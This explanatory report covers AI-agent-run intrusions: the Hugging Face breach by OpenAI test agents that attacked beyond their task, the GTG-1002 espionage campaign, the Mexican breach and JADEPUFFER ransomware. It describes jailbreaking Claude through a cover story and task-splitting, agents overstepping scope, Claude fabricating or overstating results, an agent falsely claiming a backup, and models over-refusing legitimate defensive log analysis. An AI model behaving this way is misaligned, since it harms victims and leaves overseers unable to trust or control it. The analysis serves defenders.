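# Intrusions run by AI agents, and defenders who use open-weight models to analyse them

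## Intrusions, AI agents and open-weight models: the basics

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder stole credentials (passwords, keys and tokens used to prove identity to a system) and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face then investigated the attack using another AI model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Such attacks and investigations used to require skilled people at every step, but software can now do much of the work in both.

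### How an intrusion unfolds

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, from first entry to theft, damage or the intruder's removal. Security staff describe intrusions in stages, and many use the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE sorts behaviour into "tactics", the attacker's reasons for acting, and lists the techniques that serve each one. The edition that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced in October has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for corporate networks. Readers need only a few of the tactics to follow most cases.

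An attack on Larkfield Tiles, an invented wholesaler with a web shop, a shared file server and a customer database, might go as follows. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of Larkfield's systems can be reached from the internet and who works there. The attacker then gains initial access, perhaps through an unpatched flaw in the web shop or a password that an employee used on two sites. The web shop's account can do little more than show pages and take orders, so the next step is privilege escalation, which means gaining higher-level permissions, such as an administrator's. An administrator can read files that the shop's account can't, and one of those files may hold a credential for the file server. With that credential, the attacker can begin lateral movement, spreading from the first compromised machine to others in the organisation, until the attacker reaches the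 customer database. Then the attacker copies the records out, which MITRE calls exfiltration, or encrypts or destroys them, which it calls impact.

Throughout this sequence, the attacker has to keep open a channel for instructing compromised machines and collecting results, known as command and control. The middle stages also repeat. Someone who reaches Larkfield's file server has to look around again, try for higher permissions and hunt for another credential. Much of an intrusion therefore consists of repeatedly trying something, reading the result and trying something else.

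### What an agent is, and how many can run

An AI agent works in the same kind of loop. It is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, and it chooses and carries out successive actions towards a goal. Without tools, a language model only produces text, so a command it writes has no effect until someone runs it. The term "agent" comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where it means anything that receives an observation of its surroundings and responds with an action, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*.

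The software around the model is called a harness or scaffold. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs an action, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next action. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the same cycle. A harness also tracks the state of a job, a function listed in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*. The mechanism is not specific to attack or defence. For example, Larkfield's own administrator could ask an agent why the web shop is slow, and it would read a log, find that the disk is full and look for whatever filled it.

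Developers often confine an agent's actions to a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The sandbox limits what code the model can run and what that code can access outside it.

Since an agent is software, anyone who can pay for the computing can run a thousand of them. In a harmless example from January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor had divided them into planners, workers and judges. Commonly, a lead agent splits a task and hands the parts to specialised subagents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that errors can then pass from one agent to the next, and that agents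 built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

An intrusion can still involve hundreds of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established from OpenAI's records that the OpenAI evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

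### Three degrees of autonomy

News reports use "AI-powered attack" for very different things. At the low end, AI helps a human attacker. Someone who wants to steal from Larkfield asks a model for a convincing email or a piece of malware, then carries out the break-in themselves. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that most known examples before the Hugging Face case were either like this or automated single tasks.

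The best numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. Although 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a product built for agent work, most accounts still used AI chiefly for preparation, so the choice of tool is weak evidence of autonomy. The data cover only Anthropic customers whom the company caught and knew enough about to classify, so an attacker running a downloaded model would not appear in them.

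With more autonomy, an AI agent scans Larkfield's systems, gets in and moves around, stopping only for people to approve the main steps. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 worked this way. Its operators used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of the medium-risk accounts each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to the scaffolding that chained those techniques together.

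In an agent-run intrusion, at the high end of the range, AI runs every step after launch. In June 2025 *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set out a six-level scale, from no tools to full autonomy. It placed most real security systems in the middle and called the top level an "aspirational goal". Thirteen months later Hugging Face reported an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". That is well past the middle of the scale but not quite at the top, which requires an AI to handle all security tasks in all conditions. The line between agent-run intrusions and those with more human involvement is also unclear, because a person who approves every request without reading it has effectively handed over the decisions.

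"End to end" describes how an attack is carried out and leaves open who chose the target or the goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same phrase for tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring attack or defence skills. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people build the network and set the target, and the model already has access when the attack starts. A criminal could likewise name Larkfield as the target in one sentence, start an agent and do nothing more.

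In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had set the agents a test of hacking skill, and the agents targeted Hugging Face on their own. OpenAI describes actions "that no human directed". *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center commentary for security practitioners, makes the same point about the goal. Hugging Face's "end to end" description was accurate, although the company published it five days before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and did not yet know who was behind the attack.

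### What the defender has to work with

Larkfield's defenders see the intruder only through security telemetry, the logs and alerts that their systems record about activity on them. Nearly all of this telemetry records ordinary work. MITRE's catalogue lists 106 kinds of such data for corporate networks, including logons, newly started programs, network connections and opened files.

Detection software searches the telemetry for suspicious patterns and raises alerts. Somebody then has to triage the alerts, deciding which are real, which are urgent and which to drop. Suppose Larkfield's machines produce two million records a day and the software wrongly flags one in ten thousand. The company would get 200 false alerts a day, though it might suffer only one serious intrusion in several years. An intruder's logon with a stolen password can look exactly like an employee's, so the useful evidence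 is often a combination of events, such as an odd logon followed by an odd file transfer. Hugging Face used a language model to triage its telemetry, and correlating several signals exposed the compromise.

Defenders mostly keep people in charge of this work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive AI systems and found that 39 of the offensive systems were highly autonomous, while the defensive ones mostly assisted human analysts. Some of that caution is sensible, because a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down Larkfield's web shop causes the same outage an attacker could.

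Incident response follows detection and involves containing the intrusion, establishing what happened and restoring systems. To establish what happened, analysts build a timeline by collecting records from every affected machine, putting them in order and separating the intruder's actions from everyone else's. They note which credentials the intruder touched, since Larkfield must replace each one, and the intruder could use any it missed to get back in. They also extract indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an address or a file that show an attacker was present, and search the rest of the network for them.

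Intrusions run by AI agents are hard to analyse because of the volume of material. Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered attacker actions. At one minute each, a single analyst would need 293 hours to read them, or more than seven working weeks. Analysts filter and group actions instead of reading line by line, but Hugging Face estimated that even this usually takes days, during which the intruder may still hold working credentials. The investigators on OpenAI's side had even more to read, with over 70,000 messages and files and some 1,300 very long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

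### Hosted models, open-weight models and guardrails

A defender who wants AI to read the logs has to choose where the model runs. A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay with the provider, and the user sends text to the provider's service and gets text back. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the weights, modify them and run the model on their own machines. A user who runs a model privately has to supply the computers, but no data goes back to the model's developer, and AISI adds that nobody else can change or withdraw the model in the middle of a job.

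Guardrails are the refusal training and filters that stop a model from helping with requests judged dangerous. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline. The provider of a hosted model can also screen requests with classifiers (separate AI systems), monitor use over time and ban accounts. These measures depend on controlling access. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add them too, but users can avoid them by downloading the weights and running the model themselves. The downloaded weights keep the refusal training, though AISI's researchers consider it often easy to reverse. Developers also cannot recall copies of the weights once they are published.

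The filters on a hosted model have to draw a line through work that attackers and defenders share. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw);
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign use, which includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it.

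Anthropic does not intend to block anything in the benign group, but it keeps a "safety margin" by blocking requests that do not look very clearly safe. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which blocks more attackers but also more defenders.

A log from a real intrusion is hard to place on either side of this line. Suppose Larkfield's analyst pastes in five hundred of the intruder's commands and asks what they do. An attacker whose tool keeps failing could paste in the same commands and ask the same question. The filter receives only the text, which is full of working attack material. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when hosted models blocked its requests.

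*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused legitimate requests, using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate for the rest (11.2%). A predictor of refusals that used the meaning of the whole prompt scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while one that used only attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests rather than only to particular words, and a defender can't remove that resemblance by swapping a word or two.

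Prompts in which the user claimed to be a defender, such as "I'm on the blue team", drew refusals 21.8% of the time. The rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers rewrote those prompts without the claim. Attackers make the same claim, so a model has some reason to distrust it. The study also found a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, but that figure deserves less weight because the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts were in that group.

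The study is also an imperfect match for the Hugging Face case. It tested models from 2024, which refused none of the prompts classed as log analysis. Those prompts shared little vocabulary with attacks, whereas Hugging Face submitted the attacker's own commands in bulk. Whether a model refuses probably depends more on the log's contents than on how the analyst describes the task.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and authorisation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of its stated intent, weighing how much it would help an attack against how much it would help defence. Users would then gain nothing by lying about their intent. But this approach still struggles with the pasted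 log, because its substance is the same whoever sends it.

With vetted access, the provider checks who the defenders are before any conversation and gives them a model with fewer cyber restrictions than the public version. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as revised in October 2026, has a tier for incident response and malware analysis, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for that tier within two days. Larkfield would need to apply before the break-in, because the intruder at Hugging Face needed only a weekend.

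## The 2025 espionage campaign in which people approved the main steps

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to attack other organisations. It spent the next ten days tracing the activity and banning accounts. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

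The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gives no exact number. Some press coverage confused attempts with successes. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, summarised the claim as at least 30 breaches. If a handful means about five, around five in six attempts failed, and Anthropic does not explain why they failed.

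The campaign belongs in the middle of the range of autonomy, because people decided whether Claude should go on to each new stage.

### Who did what

The operators built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. After an operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small jobs, assigned them to Claude subagents, tracked the results and determined the next requests. The operators got past Claude's refusal training by passing the work off as legitimate security testing and dividing it into pieces too small to reveal its purpose.

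| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once and catalogued hundreds of services | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
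| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Made the final decision on what to take and keep |
| Documentation | Recorded the whole attack so that work could resume later | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

In one of two worked examples Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. In its shorter web summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

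Claude took many actions without these approvals. In the database example, it created an account for getting back in later and downloaded the results before the operator reviewed anything. A victim would regard either action as serious in itself.

### How fast it went

At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The web summary first gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", roughly a thousand times too high, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.

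The corrected rate of several requests a second shows that software was sending them, since nobody types that fast. Anthropic argues that even this rate proves the model was working autonomously and not as an assistant answering questions. But the rate is weaker evidence about who or what was making the decisions, because a conventional scanner following a fixed script also works at that speed. The volume of text supports Anthropic's argument better. Claude took in far more data than it wrote, whereas a person asking for advice would have received long explanations. The imbalance suggests that Claude was sifting stolen material.

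Within a stage, Claude worked at the speed of software running continuously and in parallel, but the campaign as a whole was slower because it depended on human approval. After listing a target's systems, Claude did not start probing them until a person had reviewed the list. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Even an approval that takes five minutes can delay an attack overnight if the reviewer has finished work for the day.

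### Where the 80 to 90 percent comes from

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It says it based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It has not published a count of tasks or a rule for weighing one task against another.

Anthropic has also described the 80 to 90 percent figure in several ways. In the full report it is a share of "tactical operations", with people contributing 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the web summary it is a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests what the company's models can do, gave the most concrete version when he testified to Congress in December 2025. He wrote in his statement, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), that Claude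 automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks and that people reviewed its output and directed it in the rest.

These versions are not interchangeable. In the two worked examples, humans account for only about 3 to 5 percent of the time, if short estimates are paired with short and long with long. So the headline figure can't be a share of hours. A share of tasks depends on how one divides the work, since checking twenty stolen passwords could count as one task or twenty.

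The estimate also seems to leave out the hardest human work. Klein said that people had to build the framework, and that this was the most difficult part of the system. Anthropic can see only what customers do with Claude, so its data would not show an operator trying a password by hand or another team taking over a compromised network. The figure may be about right for the hands-on work after an operator had entered a target. It is probably too high as a share of the whole operation, and nobody outside Anthropic has the records to correct it.

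Graham also estimated that Claude, under one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team, though he called the estimate preliminary. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar number. Anthropic has not shown how it reached this figure or the earlier percentage.

### Why people had to check the results

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally made data up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham said it sometimes reported success when it had failed.

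Errors like these matter more in an intrusion than in most office work, because each step builds on the one before. An operator who believes an invented password is real will plan the next step around a system the group can't enter. Trying the password creates a failed logon, which may alert the defenders. A false report that the group already has the data could lead it to abandon a target too early.

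The framework could test some claims automatically. For exploits, it looked for a signal returned by the target system, which is harder to fabricate than a sentence in a summary. Claude also tested stolen credentials itself, but the operators had to trust its account of the results. No simple test can establish whether a document is secret or valuable, because someone has to know what is already public.

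Anthropic says that these errors forced the operators to validate all claimed results carefully, and calls them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This seems inconsistent with its own timings, because ten minutes is too short to carefully validate four hours of work. Either the operators checked less than Anthropic supposes, or they did much of the checking where Anthropic could not see it, in which case the human share of the work was larger than Anthropic estimated.

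### What the sceptics said

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report, mainly because they could not check any of its claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who said such reports normally include addresses, file fingerprints and the attackers' techniques. Anthropic did not name any of the tools the group used. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for another group that used language models and was also believed to be linked to China.

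Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress the same under oath. Anthropic later filled one of the gaps by attributing 30 techniques from MITRE's catalogue to the campaign in its study of banned accounts. Fingerprints of common open-source tools would have been of limited use, since legitimate testers run the same software. But when indicators are shared privately, everyone else has to rely on the company's account.

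Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* records that the security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Anthropic had something to gain. It ended the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, and Graham used the case before Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open-weight models. But much of the report is embarrassing for Anthropic, and a company writing an advertisement would probably have left out that its model was tricked with a cover story, helped to steal from real organisations and made things up while doing so.

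Critics also complained that the attackers had used ordinary tools. Anthropic agrees, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques, but the company considers it new that a model coordinated the tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard software would have handled just as well. Anthropic has not published the comparison with conventional automation needed to answer her objection.

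Others thought the models weren't good enough. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time but didn't do the same for other users. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats his remark, which he first made to Ars Technica. He misread the figure of 80 to 90 percent, which is the share of the work AI did, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. Researchers quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input. The Hugging Face intrusion disproved that as a general claim within a year, though it doesn't show what Claude did in September 2025.

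Anthropic based its attribution of the campaign to China on technical evidence from the network that hid the operators' location, on the choice of targets and on working patterns, including breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one, and suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. That is possible, but the operators also took some trouble to hide, and they may just have wanted the best coding model available.

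### How Anthropic caught the group and read the data

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. Automated monitoring flagged the activity, and people then took over. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the delay was due to the hidden network, the division of the attack into harmless-looking pieces, and the cover story that had fooled the model. Anthropic could monitor the group only because Claude is a hosted model.

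When Anthropic investigated what Claude had done, its threat intelligence team used the model "extensively" to analyse the enormous amount of data that the investigation generated. The company gives no further detail, such as which jobs Claude did, how much time it saved or how staff checked its conclusions.

Claude wrote detailed notes throughout the attacks, listing the services it found and the credentials it collected. Such notes would give an investigator a good start on a timeline, but Claude had also reported successes that never happened. The investigators, like the attackers, therefore had to check which of the reported break-ins were real, and they confirmed a handful.

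### The breach of Mexican government agencies

A case with better evidence followed within months. On 24 February 2026 the cybersecurity company Gambit Security disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against federal and state bodies in Mexico, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) attributes the breach of nine agencies to a single operator working from late December to mid-February, while Live Science describes a small group.

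According to SC Media, Gambit found that the attackers had stolen nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with civil registry files, voter lists and government employees' credentials. Mexico has far fewer people than that, so the figure can't be a count of individuals. The tax authority and the national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach.

Check Point considers the set-up similar to GTG-1002's but notes that investigators recovered a forensic record of the Mexican attacks, whereas the earlier case rests on what Anthropic saw through its own service. That record allowed a second company, the security firm Dragos, to examine some of the material, the sort of outside check that Beaumont and djnn had wanted in November. Dragos analysed 350 files and other traces from the attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area and found that most were malicious scripts written by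 AI. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) summarises that work.

Anthropic had warned that less experienced and less well-funded groups might soon manage attacks on the scale of GTG-1002's. If Check Point is right that a lone operator carried out the Mexican attacks, one criminal without state backing probably got into more organisations than the "handful" GTG-1002 breached. The comparison is rough, because nobody has shown that the Mexican agencies were as well defended as GTG-1002's targets.

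These attackers still made mistakes while using AI. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an April 2026 intrusion that it links to the same run of activity. The attackers repeatedly failed to collect the files they wanted and fixed one numbered script after another, which Unit 42 considers consistent with help from a language model. They also left their own chat interface open to the internet, where the researchers found it.

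## JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. In late June 2026, somebody did this to a company's live production database. The security firm Sysdig concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". An earlier candidate, PromptLock, turned out to be a university prototype (SiliconANGLE, *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack*, 2026).

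Most of what is known about JADEPUFFER comes from Sysdig, as WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* notes. Sysdig sells software for detecting attacks on cloud systems, and the report by Michael Clark, who directs its threat research, recommends that kind of software. But Sysdig also published samples of the attacker's code, timestamps and indicators of compromise, so outsiders can check more of its reasoning than they could with the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

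### From an old flaw to a deleted database

The attack began on a machine running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. A flaw in older versions, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, lets anyone who can reach the machine run code on it without logging in. According to Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There*, version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in May 2025, more than a year before the attack.

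Once inside, the agent searched for credentials to AI services, cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and databases. It copied Langflow's own database, scanned the internal network and opened a file store that still had its default password. It also set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

The real target was a separate server, also reachable from the internet, that ran a database and Nacos, a program from Alibaba that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's credentials, then attacked Nacos in several ways at once. One relied on a flaw from 2021 and another on a default signing key that had been public since 2020. Trend Micro counts the default key among the agent's successes, but Clark reports that the agent gave up on that approach after the server responded that it used a custom key. The agent also used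 its database access to create its own Nacos administrator account.

The agent's first login to the new account failed at 19:34:36, and 12 seconds later it was testing two possible explanations. It deleted the account and recreated it by a different method 31 seconds after the failure, then logged in successfully 11 seconds later.

The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. It went on to delete whole databases, including some whose names suggest customer and user records.

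### Why paying would have been useless

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere, so the attacker had no key to give a victim who paid the ransom. The key would have restored only the configuration records anyway, because the agent had deleted the other databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed them up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

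The Bitcoin address is also doubtful, because it appears as an example throughout Bitcoin developer documentation. A language model could easily have reproduced it from its training data. Trend Micro concludes that the attacker did not control it. Clark is less sure, because the address belongs to a working wallet. It has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and every deposit was moved out immediately. The owner could be the attacker or a stranger who collects money that people send there by mistake.

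The failed login and the lost key suggest that the agent was good at fixing problems the computer reported to it but poor at planning for a later step of the crime. When the login failed, the agent got an error to work on. Throwing away the key caused no error, since the encryption worked and the note appeared as planned. The mistake would have mattered only later, if the victim had paid.

Whoever launched the attack bears some of the blame. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, considers the operator unskilled for not making sure the keys were stored. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him comparing the behaviour to an amateur's. An experienced extortionist would probably have put the key in the agent's instructions or tested the decryption first. Clark writes that the skill needed to run ransomware "has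 dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent". This case supports that claim only for wrecking a database, not for collecting a ransom.

### How well the traces exclude a person or a script

Sysdig never saw the model, its instructions or the harness around it. The firm inferred from the traces the attack left that an AI had carried it out. That inference has to be weighed against the possibility that a person typed the commands, a fixed script ran them, or a person directed an AI tool one step at a time.

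The attacker's code was full of plain-language comments explaining each action and which databases offered the best return. People rarely annotate code they will use only once, but language models do so by default. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence about who controlled the attack, because a person could have asked a chatbot for scripts and pasted them in.

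A person working unaided could hardly have found the fault and written 15 lines of new code in the 31 seconds the repair took. Nobody is likely to have written a script that anticipated all the problems the attacker handled, although a script could have worked that fast. A careful programmer might have included a fallback for a failed login, but the attacker also adjusted when a storage service replied in an unexpected format, and worked out why one database could not be deleted. Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code.

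The best evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack came from a trap set by Sysdig. Clark's first report mentions only that the attacker had understood text planted on the target. He explained the method in August, in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026). Sysdig had hidden the location of a resource in ordinary sentences, sometimes written in a rare language, and encoded them. The attacker decoded the passage, worked out the location and went there. Conventional software searches for fixed patterns, and the passage contained none. The attacker did the same in sessions weeks apart, so a lucky hit is unlikely.

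Reworr and Volkov (2024) had already tried this kind of trap in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They set up a decoy server with planted instructions for language models and also analysed response times. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and only eight potential AI agents, roughly one in a million. By August 2026, according to Clark, Sysdig was tracking more than 100 attackers who used agents. The two counts measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but attackers' use of agents was clearly no longer a novelty.

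The planted text also suggests that the Langflow machine was a decoy. Sysdig does not call it one in its reports, but the firm could place text on it and record what the attacker did there, and the machine remained unpatched after the attack became public. If it was a decoy, some of the credentials the agent found may have been bait, and its success on that machine is weak evidence of how it would fare on a defended network. Clark describes the database server as a third party's, and Sysdig based its account of the damage there on the code it captured.

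Clark lists the Bitcoin address as a fourth piece of evidence that an AI carried out the attack. It adds little, since he also says he cannot tell whether the model made the address up or the operator supplied it.

The evidence that a model chose the individual actions is strong, but there is much weaker evidence that nobody was supervising it. Truesec's *AI Used in Ransomware Attack* argues that there is too little information to tell whether the agent worked alone or a person evaluated each step before giving the next instruction. Constant supervision is unlikely, because the gaps of 12 and 19 seconds in the login repair left time to press a button but hardly to evaluate anything. But somebody could have stepped in between stages, for instance to approve the encryption.

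### What people had to set up

A person chose the victim, set up the command-and-control server and a server for stolen data, and pointed the agent at its target. Clark told the press this within days of his report, and CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes him. Trend Micro's statement that nobody picked the target is therefore wrong.

A person probably also supplied the administrator's credentials for the database. Clark's report lists their origin as unknown, because Sysdig never saw the agent find them. Sysdig later clarified that a human had provided them after an earlier compromise, according to McCann (2026) in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*. The agent needed no credentials to enter the Langflow machine, although some coverage treats these as the way in. It used them to enter the database server, where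 it did all the serious damage.

This weakens the claim that the agent managed every stage of the attack. Sysdig describes lateral movement from the first machine to the second, but nothing the agent is known to have found on the first machine led to the second. The database was exposed to the internet, and the agent apparently already had the password. The agent did look for ways to spread, but the case is poor evidence that it could have reached the database without help.

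Somebody must also have provided a model, a harness and some instructions. Nobody has publicly identified the model. CyberScoop reports signs that the attacker used several models, but its details concern keys for AI services that the agent collected from the victim, and collecting those keys doesn't show that the agent ran on those services.

Walton complains that many reports use "JADEPUFFER" for the AI, although Sysdig coined the name for the operator. He worries that this shifts blame from criminals to software. Clark agrees about the facts and told the podcast that "there's always a human behind it". The attack still counts as an agent-run intrusion if nobody intervened after the launch. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, approved each new stage.

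### The attacker's return in July

The same attacker soon returned to the same Langflow machine, using the same flaw. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described the second attack on 20 July. This time the agent tried to deploy a finished ransomware program, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE, instead of improvising scripts for the encryption. ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, many of them used in AI work, such as model weights and training data.

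The new program also corrects the earlier mistake with the key. It encrypts each encryption key with a public key built into the program, so only someone with the matching private key can recover it. An attacker who kept the private key can therefore sell a working decryption. Sysdig does not know whether a person or a model made the improvement. Clark said on the podcast that it is hard to tell whether AI built a program of this kind, though he suspects it did.

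The agent ran into another failure when it tried to download the ransomware, so it wrote and revised a series of scripts to get the program running outside the restricted environment it had entered. This took less than five and a half minutes. Clark later said that the machine held no AI models, so the attack did not show what ENCFORGE would do to a company that trains them.

A company can copy a trained model like any other file, so Sysdig overstates the difference from other data when it suggests that victims can't simply restore one. Clark himself recommends keeping offline copies. A victim without them could face the full cost of rebuilding a customised model, which Sysdig estimates at $75,000 to $500,000, and would have to reconstruct the training data first if that was on the same machine.

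Sysdig linked the two attacks through the email address in both ransom notes. On the podcast, Crystal Morin, a strategist at the firm, said instead that the link was an identical cryptocurrency wallet, but the second note that Sysdig published contains no wallet address. Clark also mentioned a shared network address, so the link does not depend on Morin's recollection. That the email address appeared in both notes also suggests it was a real contact, not one the model invented.

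### Why old flaws were enough

The agent got in through a flaw that Langflow's developers had already fixed, and found a default password that nobody had changed, so the attacks needed no zero-days. Clark argues that neglected machines are now in more danger because agents make it almost free to try every published flaw. Truesec is less impressed, noting that some ransomware groups were already using scripts to attack small organisations and could make money even if many attempts failed.

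Trying known flaws in bulk was already easy before agents. An agent adds knowledge of what to do after getting in. A script can handle only the products its author planned for. The JADEPUFFER agent recognised the file store, could supply its factory password and changed its own code when it got an unexpected reply. Clark admitted that he had not been very familiar with that product. He said that human attackers have to stop and research unfamiliar software, whereas the agent could exploit it almost at once.

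The case can't show that agents are limited to old flaws, because a machine left with an old flaw will mostly attract attackers who use old flaws. An agent using a zero-day against another product would not have appeared in Sysdig's data.

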